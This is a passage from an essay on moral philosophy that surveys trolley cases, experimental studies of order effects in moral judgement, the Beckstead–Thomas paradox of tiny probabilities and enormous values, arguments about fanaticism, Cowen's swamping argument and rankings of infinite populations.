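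Appealing to intentions doesn't solve the problem either. Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, and a pilot who bombs a factory may be fairly sure that they don't intend to kill civilians. But someone who shoots the skier certainly intends to harm the skier, and is unsure whether the skier is innocent.

Placing the threshold at one point rather than another also needs a justification. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary benefit, and breaking one ranks below any ordinary cost. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting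 is worth 5.

Let *p* be the probability that you promised. Painting is worth at least 20 only if it keeps a promise, which has probability *p*, and going to the game is worth 20 only if there was no promise, which has probability 1 − *p*. Painting therefore dominates when *p* is at least one half, and you should paint. This derivation is rigorous, and the threshold is fairly sensible for promises but much less so for killing. If dominance were the only restriction, it would be permissible to shoot someone who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney also offers an answer to the problem of combined risks, but admits that it is intuitively imperfect.

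A constraint that isn't absolute can ensure that permitted risks never add up to a forbidden one. Portmore describes one on which a person may risk murdering someone only to save at least ten people for each percentage point of risk, so a 50 per cent chance requires saving 500. Two separate 1 per cent risks together create at most a 2 per cent chance of a murder and save at least 20 people, which is enough to permit a 2 per cent risk. But this constraint also permits a certain murder to save 1,000 people, which an absolutist would never accept.

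## Does any principle fit the verdicts people give in trolley cases?

A constraint against killing, whether absolute or moderate, has to specify which killings it forbids. Most people think it leaves room for some acts that kill one person and save five. Philosophers have looked for the dividing line with a family of imaginary cases that Philippa Foot began in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed:

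- Driver: the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five.
- Switch: the driver has fainted, and a bystander can turn the trolley by throwing a switch.
- Loop: as in the switch case, but the side track curves round and rejoins the main line beyond the five. The trolley would reach them from the other side if the one worker's heavy body didn't stop it.
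- Footbridge: a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path.
- Transplant: a surgeon can save five patients only by cutting up a healthy visitor who has refused to donate any organs.

People usually judge that turning the trolley is permissible in the first three cases, but that the bystander must not push and the surgeon must not operate. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she asked agreed about the driver and the surgeon. John Mikhail later found that 90 per cent of a diverse group would allow someone to divert the trolley and 92 per cent condemned the transplant.

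Opinion about the footbridge is more divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 63 per cent favoured throwing the switch and 13 per cent opposed it, while 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. In a study from the same year, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In every country, people found throwing the switch the most acceptable and pushing the man the least, but on average about half the participants accepted the push.

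### Killing, intending, using and redirecting

Foot explained the verdicts by the principle that killing is worse than letting die. A surgeon who operates kills one person to avoid letting five die, so the principle forbids operating. The driver has to kill either one person or five, so it is better to kill one. But a bystander who throws the switch, like the surgeon, kills one person to avoid letting five die, so the principle forbids that too. Thomson thought throwing the switch was permissible and concluded that the principle was false.

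Kamm (2024) compares the problem to a murder mystery, in which detectives ask who did it and how. If it doesn't matter whether the driver or a bystander turns the trolley, the explanation presumably lies in how the one person dies.

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The bystander at the switch would still succeed if the one worker escaped, whereas the surgeon needs the visitor's organs and the bystander on the bridge needs the heavy man's body on the track. But neither the surgeon nor the bystander on the bridge needs anyone to die. If the heavy man stopped the trolley and somehow survived, the plan would still have worked. Defenders of the doctrine therefore have to say that intending a trolley to hit someone is close enough to intending to harm them.

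Kant offers a related idea, that we must not treat a person merely as a means. Thomson considers a rough test that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, which is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just beforehand. The agent could still save them at the switch, but not in the hospital or on the bridge.

The loop case is a problem for both ideas. If the worker on the loop vanished, the trolley would run round and kill the five, so the bystander needs the trolley to hit him. Yet Thomson didn't think an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference. Kamm has replied that a bystander can turn the trolley *because* it will hit the worker without turning it *in order to* hit him. This rescues a version of double effect, but it is hard to believe that whether someone may kill depends on such a fine distinction.

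One could instead say that turning the trolley is wrong in the loop case. Michael Otsuka suggested that philosophers might find it permissible only because they first met it alongside the switch case, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). In an online test, people who saw a similar case first split evenly over it. But Schwitzgebel (2013) reports that 83 per cent of about 270 philosophers gave loop and switch the same moral rating, as did 83 per cent of about 670 other people with graduate degrees. Among the philosophers who said it was worse to kill as a means than as a side effect, only 18 per cent rated loop worse than switch.

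In 1985, Thomson proposed that one may redirect a threat from five people to one, provided that the means of doing so doesn't infringe a serious right of that person. This proposal fits all five cases. Throwing a switch infringes no such right, pushing a man off a bridge does, and the surgeon isn't redirecting a threat.

It doesn't fit another of Kamm's cases. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can divert. A bystander can swing the turntable out of the way, but this will start a rockslide that kills someone nearby. Many people find this as acceptable as throwing the switch, although the bystander creates a new threat instead of redirecting an old one.

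| Case | Usual verdict | Killing is worse than letting die | Don't use harm as a means | Redirect threats, don't create them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Switch | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Loop | Permissible, but disputed | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Turntable | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
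| Footbridge | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Transplant | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Kamm developed a more complicated principle to cover the turntable case. Very roughly, a greater good may cause a lesser harm, but one may not cause a lesser harm to produce a greater good. Moving the five saves them, and this good sets off the rockslide. Some philosophers find the principle illuminating, while others doubt that such a technical difference in causal structure could matter so much. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, no solution is uncontroversial.

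### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson argued that philosophers had been trying to explain a false verdict. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) sets out her argument, in which the bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto the one worker, or turn it onto another track and die there. Morality doesn't require the bystander to die for the five, but a bystander who declines to make this sacrifice may not impose it on the worker. If so, the bystander may do nothing and let the five die.

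The ordinary switch case lacks the third option. Thomson argues that bystanders who would have been unwilling to die can't "decently" regard themselves as entitled to make someone else die instead. Other bystanders might have been willing to die, but the worker still hasn't consented, and doing nothing is permissible. Thomson concludes that neither kind of bystander may throw the switch. Foot's principle then fits the remaining verdicts, so there is no trolley problem left to solve.

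Shaver objects that an act can be right even if the person doing it shouldn't feel entitled to do it. Suppose I could save five lives by blackening someone's toenail, and I know that I would have refused to let mine be blackened. This is a defect in my character, but I should still save the five. Similarly, a president who once dodged the draft may be a hypocrite to introduce one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. If a bystander would have sacrificed himself, the worker's lack of consent is still a reason not to throw the switch, but most people already thought that saving the five was a stronger reason to throw it.

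Thomson's argument might work better if its principle were that a bystander may impose a harm only if morality would have required the bystander to bear it. This avoids the toenail example, since morality would require anyone to sacrifice a toenail's appearance to save five lives. But Shaver points out that we may be more confident that throwing the switch is permissible than that this principle is true.

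The three-option case seems to change people's minds. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in another comment on Schwitzgebel's post, reported that the intuition in favour of throwing the switch disappears when people consider the self-sacrifice version first. This could mean that Thomson's case brings out something they had overlooked, or only that their judgements about the switch are easy to change.

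### Unger's extra options

Peter Unger also added options, but used them to defend killing the heavy man. In one case from his *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), a trolley will kill six people unless you use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Unger expected most people to think this wrong. He then added two other ways to save the six. You could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill three people, or derail it by making it collide with a light trolley that has two people trapped inside. Unger thought that people who see all four options will prefer sending the skater to doing nothing.

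Unger's original wording produced no significant difference in Wiegmann and Meyer's online experiments (*When killing the heavy man seems right*, 2015). But 83 per cent of participants were already willing to send the skater when the only alternative was to do nothing, so that share had little room to rise.

The experimenters then wrote a case in which a train will kill nine workers unless a railway employee called Carl intervenes. Carl has six options. He can do nothing, or he can save the workers by pushing one heavy man off a bridge, dropping two people through a trapdoor, or using switches in ways that kill three, four or five people. In the last experiment, 169 participants judged both this case and an ordinary footbridge case with nine workers on the track, in either order. Among those who saw the footbridge case first, 29 per cent said that Carl should push the man. Among those who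 saw the six options first, 71 per cent chose the push, and 74 per cent then approved of it in the footbridge case too. The gap between 29 and 74 per cent is the most striking result, because both groups answered the same question about the same case.

Only one participant chose to divert the train onto the side track with five workers, the option that most resembles the ordinary switch case. If Carl may divert a train from nine people onto five but must not push anyone, that option should look like an obvious way to save the nine. A defender of the usual verdicts has to say that Carl may kill five people with a switch but must not kill one with a push. This is harder to accept than a ban on pushing when the alternative is to do nothing.

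Unger's supporters can say the extra options help people see what matters, while opponents can say a list of death tolls distracts people from how each victim would die. Wiegmann and Meyer think people may choose between these interpretations based on the moral theory they already prefer, and the experiment can't settle which is right.

### Does training make the verdicts more stable?

Philosophers' answers, like ordinary people's, can depend on how the cases are presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), 54 per cent of the philosophers rated switch and footbridge as morally equivalent when they saw switch first, and 73 per cent when they saw footbridge first. For other academics, the figures were 55 and 71 per cent. The order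 effect was no smaller among philosophers with a doctorate and expertise in ethics, at 50 and 75 per cent.

The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. When they had seen switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent when they had seen footbridge first. The experiment also included cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. Double effect was endorsed by 70 per cent of philosophers when the order of both pairs encouraged them to see a difference between the cases, and by 28 per cent when the order of both discouraged it. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them chose a principle to justify a verdict they had already reached.

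Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2, slightly good, when it came first and 4.2, slightly bad, when it came second. The footbridge case hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

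Philosophers showed about the same order effect as everyone else. The delay didn't reduce it, and neither did familiarity with the problem, specialist expertise or a previously stable opinion. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equivalently when switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. But the earlier effect on principles didn't reappear, as 59 per cent of philosophers supported double effect in one order and 62 per cent in the other. The evidence that order changes their principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

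Irrelevant details other than order also affect people's verdicts. The New Statesman (2025) describes a study in which the heavy man was called either Tyrone Paton or Chip Ellsworth III, names meant to suggest a black man and a rich white man. Conservatives reportedly treated the two alike, while liberals were more willing to push Chip. It is less clear how many such biases philosophers share. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) described the question of their expertise as "anything but settled" before a later test of five other biases.

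The usual verdicts still have some value despite these results. In the 2015 experiment, only 2 per cent of participants rated switch *worse* than the case in which Carl's counterpart pushed or dropped a man onto the track. People change their minds about whether the two cases differ, and by how much, but they very rarely reverse the order. The judgement about the switch changes most, and it is also the one Thomson eventually rejected. So if a principle fits every case except the switch, that exception counts against it less than it first appeared to.

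### Consistent judgements about a war

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found coherence in people's moral intuitions about sacrificing others when they let people choose something between the two extremes. Their 1,745 American participants judged how one country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing more of the enemy's civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save more soldiers. Participants could sacrifice no civilians, enough to save all the soldiers, or in most cases some number in between.

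Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers at stake, then the same 21 again after a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight. The researchers checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test economists use to see whether one consistent ranking could explain all of someone's choices.

For example, suppose a participant refuses to sacrifice any of 2 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers, but in another version sacrifices all of 4 million civilians to save 5 million soldiers. Write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions. In the first version, the participant chose (2, 0) over (0, 6). Since (0, 6) is better than (0, 5), this choice implies that (2, 0) is better than (0, 5). In the second version, the participant could have sacrificed half the civilians, for an outcome of (2, 2.5), but chose (0,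 5). Since (2, 2.5) is better than (2, 0), this choice implies the opposite, that (0, 5) is better than (2, 0). The participant refused to kill civilians when each death would have saved three soldiers, but agreed when each death saved only 1.25.

A participant can make up to 152 such violations across 21 versions, including ones that run through a chain of several choices. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61. The median was 45 for simulated participants whose answers varied with the numbers as the real answers did on average, but were otherwise random. Real participants made a median of zero, and between 71 and 78 per cent made none, depending on who had been willing to take part in the war.

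Someone who always spares the civilians passes this test automatically, so the best evidence comes from people who compromised. About 71 per cent of participants did so at least once, and around 60 per cent of these made no violations in a given set of 21. Participants' judgements also changed in a sensible direction. On average, they gave a civilian's life about the same weight as a soldier's when the civilians had supported the war, more weight when nobody had been willing, and more still when the soldiers had volunteered.

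The psychologist Joshua Greene explains trolley judgements as a conflict between an emotional alarm against harming people and slower reasoning about how many will die. Guzmán and colleagues argued that this model can't account for compromises, because an alarm that can't be outweighed would rule out killing even one civilian. Greene replied that the model allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) maintain that the model still can't explain why the compromises are so consistent.

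The experiment is good evidence that many people can weigh lives against a prohibition on harming bystanders without contradicting themselves. But it varied the numbers within one kind of case, and didn't test whether people treat bombing, pushing and switching consistently. Like Unger's cases, the war cases also list options with their death tolls, which may itself encourage trade-offs. And a participant's consistent ranking doesn't provide a principle that explains the ranking, or one that other participants would share.

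### Why there is no theorem here

The usual verdicts on the trolley cases are consistent with one another. Each case differs from the others in some detail, so a theory could list which acts are permissible case by case. The verdicts conflict only when we add a claim about which details matter. For instance, someone who thinks turning the trolley is permissible in the loop case can't also hold that using one person's body to save five is always wrong.

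A list of verdicts would be a poor moral theory, because it would explain nothing and give no guidance about new cases. To prove that no principle could do better, we would have to say what makes a principle explanatory instead of arbitrary. Thomson's remark about the extra bit of track is a start, but it concerns one detail of one case. Arrhenius could prove theorems about populations because conditions such as Egalitarian Dominance are precise. It would be hard to make "this difference is too trivial to matter" equally precise without begging the question against someone like Kamm. Some philosophers also believe there is no general principle to find, and they may be right.

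It is also not obvious that every available principle has an intolerable implication in these cases. Foot's principle forbids a bystander to throw the switch. Most people disagree with that verdict, but Thomson came to accept it, and about one philosopher in eight in the PhilPapers survey opposed throwing the switch. A theory that forbids a bystander to intervene is much easier to accept than one that requires a surgeon to cut up a visitor.

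## Do tiny chances of enormous value swamp everything else?

Trolley cases stipulate exactly who will live and die, but most real choices involve risk. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces a theorem about risky choices with a story. Suppose you have one happy year left, and the devil offers you tickets. If you take *n* tickets, you have a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting 10ⁿ happy years, and otherwise you die immediately.

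| Tickets | Years of life if you win | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each extra ticket multiplies the prize by ten and cuts your chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so it looks worth taking. But someone who takes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Someone who always takes the next ticket will never stop if the devil has an unlimited supply.

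Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Given any sure good, a reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite prize. A timid theory holds that at some point no increase in a prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank each prospect in a sequence above the one before without ranking the last above the first. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

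If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Starting from a sure thing, a finite number of such trades can lower the probability to any level above zero. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

This is the same kind of reasoning as the spectrum argument that led from a death to a headache. A critic of that argument could say that two neighbouring harms differ in kind, but probability runs smoothly from 1 to 0 with no natural place to stop. The proof doesn't assume that all prospects are comparable, since a theory that calls two neighbouring tickets incomparable counts as timid. Letting a random draw decide when to stop doesn't help either, if the question is which tickets are better.

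### Refusing the next ticket

The most natural reason to refuse a ticket is that there is a limit to how good extra years can be. Someone with ten tickets has a 99 per cent chance of living for 10 billion years. They could reasonably decide that another 90 billion aren't worth even a small risk, and that decision hardly seems monstrous.

A limit on how good things can get is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. If a rescue could save 100 billion people instead of 10 billion, each of the extra people has as much to lose as anyone else. A limit on how *bad* things can get is even harder to accept, because it implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, torturing another billion people makes almost no difference.

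A limit on value also affects choices at ordinary odds. Suppose that 10 billion extra happy years would bring a life very close to the limit. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin decides the outcome of two options:

- A: 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads, or an hour of misery on tails.
- B: 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, or an hour and one second of misery on tails.

The extra years in B add so little value that an extra second of misery can outweigh them, so the theory ranks A higher.

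Another timid approach, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because we can describe outcomes so finely that each is very improbable. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of a gamble, the best and worst outcomes that are sufficiently unlikely, except to break ties. But if the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 still counts in full, and a large enough prize at those odds beats any sure good. Just below the cut-off, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

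Timid theories, which put a limit on value, also favour some long shots. Imagine a utopia whose records describe a long and happy past, though a few people suspect the records were faked. Its citizens can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true, or give a few people a similar benefit if they are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing, while helping a few people would add much more if they are false. A timid theory can therefore recommend the second option, even though forgery is unlikely. Timidity was supposed to rule out bets like this, so its advantage over recklessness is smaller than it seems.

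### Taking every ticket

Expected value theory, which ranks prospects by their expected value, is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. Combined with the total view, it is therefore reckless about creating good lives. Recklessness also causes problems outside the example of the devil.

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and you get 2ⁿ units of value if that happens on toss *n*. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Any actual result is finite, so whatever you won, you would swap it for another go. It seems to follow that a second gamble is better than the first, although the two are exactly alike.

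Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a gamble of this kind, even if it rejects expected value theory. It must therefore give up one of two principles:

1. If a prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better prospect.
2. If a prospect turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

Both are hard to doubt. The timid theories they consider satisfy both.

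Reckless theories also tend to rank even a tiny chance of an infinite reward above any finite good. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize should be better too. Suppose our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia of finite value or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Under a reckless theory, they should keep looking, even as the evidence that they will fail grows stronger.

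Beckstead and Thomas think the practical effects today might be smaller, since helping humanity survive and flourish seems sensible whether or not infinite value is possible. But our reasons for acting would still be strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover a way to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

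### Wilkinson's defence

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Its central example is a choice between two donations of $2,000. One pays for bednets that are certain to prevent a death from malaria, and the other pays for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson holds that the research is the better option even if the chance that your donation achieves this is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and that it would still be better if the bednets saved a billion people.

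Wilkinson cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Such mistakes are a reason to be careful, but they don't show that passing up a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is a mistake. A person can understand that the chance isn't zero and still think it too small to justify letting a child die.

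The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to relying on long-run averages, because a person lives only once and won't repeat a gamble often enough for it to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on very many people's choices, so gambles that rarely succeed can still be worthwhile collectively. This reply works for a chance of one in a million, but not for the positronium research. If ten billion people each made such a donation every day for a billion years, the chance that even one donation would succeed would be below 1 in 10⁷⁸. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many people who make choices, but then it is unclear how to add up the results.

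The stronger part of Wilkinson's case is a dilemma for anyone who rejects long shots. If one gamble is better than another, it should seemingly remain better when we multiply all the values by the same number. Timid theories with a limit on value violate this. Suppose a theory scores saving *v* lives as *v*/(*v* + 100). Saving 10 people for certain then scores 0.09, and a 90 per cent chance of saving 20 scores 0.15, so the gamble is better. If we multiply the numbers of people by a hundred, the sure thing scores 0.91 and the gamble 0.86, so the sure thing is better.

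A theory can avoid this reversal and still reject long shots, but only by holding that at some tiny probability, no prize is better than a sure good, however trivial. Then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where the lower chance of saving lives, no matter how many, is no better than the higher chance of a moment's pleasure. The reversal is much easier to accept, since a person could think it reasonable to be more cautious when thousands of lives are at stake than when ten are.

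### Lives in distant galaxies

Wilkinson also revives an objection from a 1981 article by McMahan. On the average view, whether it would be good to have a child can depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Theories with a limit on value have a similar problem, because the value of helping someone now depends on how close the world already is to the limit.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has a version of this problem. In their example, a distant galaxy that we can't affect may contain *n* happy lives, and we can create lives here in one of two ways. The columns give the probability of each situation.

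| | *p* | *q* | 1 − *p* − *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that option B creates here | 0 | *n* | 0 |
| Lives that option C creates here | *N* | 0 | 0 |

Suppose *N* is a trillion times *n*, and *p* is a trillion times *q*. Option C is then a trillion times as likely as option B to create lives, and would create a trillion times as many, so it seems obviously better. But if we include the distant galaxy, B gives a total of *n* lives with probability *p* + *q*, and C gives a total of *n* + *N* lives with the slightly lower probability *p*. On a timid theory, C is no better than B for some values of *n*, *p* and *q*.

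This looks like a strong argument for recklessness, but *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that reckless theories can't satisfy the general principle behind it either. That principle, called separability, is that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better.

Russell's proof uses three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss *n*, and then tosses a separate bonus coin.

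| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |

Lottery W has a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. With the same probabilities, X gives 1, 3, 7 and so on. So W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. By separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But X and Y together always give the same number of lives as two copies of W, so neither combination can be better.

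Separability in its general form therefore can't be a reason to prefer recklessness. Russell finds that restricted versions still support recklessness if we strengthen the other assumptions, but that every consistent view is very strange. The same is true of another of Wilkinson's arguments, that opponents of long shots must sometimes reject a ranking they know they would accept if they learned more. Recklessness still has some advantage, because expected value theory with no limit on value violates separability only for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, while timid theories violate it in simple cases like the choice between B and C.

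Christian Tarsney defends a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney criticises theories that reject long shots, but doesn't conclude that we must accept them. Under the alternative, permissivism, some long shots and sure things have no fixed ranking, so a person may choose either. This doesn't require anyone to take an absurd gamble, but it still permits some, and a person who finds those gambles monstrous may not want to permit them.

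### Cowen's argument about swamping

One value can swamp the others even when outcomes are certain. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argues that this threatens any theory that can compare all outcomes and gives some weight to utility, or total welfare. McLaughlin restates the argument in *Getting on a different train*, an essay for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

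Suppose society A is far better than society B in freedom, justice, culture and everything else except utility. Now suppose we keep adding utility to B and leave the rest unchanged. If B eventually becomes better than A, utility has overridden every other value. If it never does, extra utility must come to count for almost nothing.

Cowen's proof relies on the fact that if a sequence of real numbers keeps rising but never passes some ceiling, the gaps between consecutive terms must shrink towards zero. For example, suppose utility *u* contributes 100*u*/(*u* + 1,000) points to a society's score. At a utility of 1,000 it contributes 50 points, and at 1 million about 99.9. From then on, no increase in utility, however large, can make up for a loss of culture worth 0.1 points.

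Cowen admits that this may be tolerable. It seems less bad for one value to stop mattering in some cases than for one value to make all the others irrelevant. But a ceiling has odd effects. If we discovered that the Earth's population was much larger than the census showed, the value of a large group of existing lives could almost disappear. A narrower ceiling, on the value of adding people with barely good lives, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but doesn't help with Cowen's other examples:

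- Methuselah: a person can have two hundred ecstatic and profound years, or aeons of life barely worth living.
- The cure: everyone on a very crowded Earth is about to die of a disease. Dialysis would give them all thirty more years barely worth living, while a cure would give two billion people thirty healthy years and leave the rest to die.
- The chairs: we can give twenty million people fantastically happy lives, or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable.
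- Prometheus: we can prevent two hundred million years of torture for one person, or prevent slight discomfort for an enormous number of people in chairs.

McLaughlin finds a common recipe in these cases. We start with an obvious choice between two options, then add tiny amounts of something to the worse one until they outweigh everything else or stop counting. The amounts can be of pleasure, pain or probability, and we can spread them over people, times or possible outcomes. The same recipe produces "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth giving up the wallet.

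McLaughlin includes a gamble from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which pressing a button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the utility in existence and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected utility by 2 per cent. Ten presses raise it by about 22 per cent, but leave only about a 0.1 per cent chance that anything still exists. Like the ticket case, this gamble is repeated, but a 49 per cent risk of destroying the world isn't tiny. One can refuse the first press without being timid, since timidity concerns only slight drops in probability.

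Other famous objections don't fit the recipe. McLaughlin mentions Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. Most people wouldn't want to spend their lives in it, but their reason has nothing to do with large numbers. The case of the surgeon who cuts up one visitor to save five patients doesn't involve adding up tiny benefits either. And as Cowen notes, a theory that gives utility no weight avoids the argument. The recipe is therefore a problem mainly for theories that add up welfare, including many that also give weight to rights or equality.

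In the 1996 article, Cowen called it a surrender to give up the assumption that all outcomes are comparable. Cowen has since rejected that assumption, and McLaughlin thinks rejecting it is probably the right response.

### Infinitely many people

All the prizes in the ticket case are finite, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that current cosmology leaves open various kinds of infinite value. If infinitely many people have good lives, the total is infinite whether or not we save someone's life, so comparing totals no longer tells us what to do. We could try to rank infinite populations by two simpler principles instead:

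1. If an outcome is better for some people and worse for nobody, it is better.
2. It doesn't matter who is who, so two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which people have which lives.

These principles conflict. The people can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. In world 1, every even-numbered person has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In world 2, only every fourth person has welfare 1, and the rest have 0.

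| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| World 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

By the first principle, world 1 is better than world 2, because it is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody. But each world has infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0. We can turn world 1 into world 2 by giving person 2's life to person 4, person 4's to person 8, person 6's to person 12 and so on, and sharing out the lives at 0 among everyone else. Nobody is left over, so by the second principle the worlds are equally good.

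This contradiction doesn't depend on transitivity, because both verdicts are about the same pair of worlds. Giving up the first principle would mean that helping infinitely many people without making anyone worse off might be no improvement, which is very hard to accept. It seems better to restrict the second principle to reshuffles of finitely many people. World 1 is then better than world 2, even though each contains the same number of lives of each kind. That is strange, but few people have firm intuitions about infinite reshuffles.

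The restricted principles are consistent, and given a standard axiom of set theory, there are complete rankings of such infinite populations that satisfy them. But the economist Luc Lauwers proved in 2010 that none of these rankings has an explicit description, so nobody could write one down and use it to make a decision.

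## Do the results bind every moral theory, or only systematic ones?

Richard Yetter Chappell, the critic of constraints, has argued online that the puzzles about huge populations and tiny probabilities, often treated as objections to utilitarianism, are puzzles for everyone. Any full moral theory needs an account of beneficence, our reason to do good, and of how to act when we don't know what will happen. Ross counted beneficence among our basic duties, so a follower of Ross has to know which outcome is better whenever no other duty applies. Even John Rawls, a leading opponent of utilitarianism, wrote that a doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Chappell suspects that utilitarians get the criticism because their theory is clear enough to give answers. A theory that gives no answer has a gap, and he expects that any consistent way of filling it would look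 just as bad.

A critic replied that the puzzles arise only for people who accept some very formal assumptions. In the ticket case, each ticket multiplies your remaining years by ten and adds a small risk of immediate death. The critic would draw a ball from an urn before each ticket, take the ticket if the ball is black, and stop for good if it isn't. If nine balls in ten are black and each goes back after the draw, someone following this policy takes nine tickets on average and has just under a 1 per cent chance of dying. The critic thinks this is a reasonable balance of risk and reward. The policy looks inconsistent only if every choice has to express an attitude to expected outcomes, so that anyone who takes a ninth ticket must also want a tenth. The critic sees no proof that choices have to express such an attitude.

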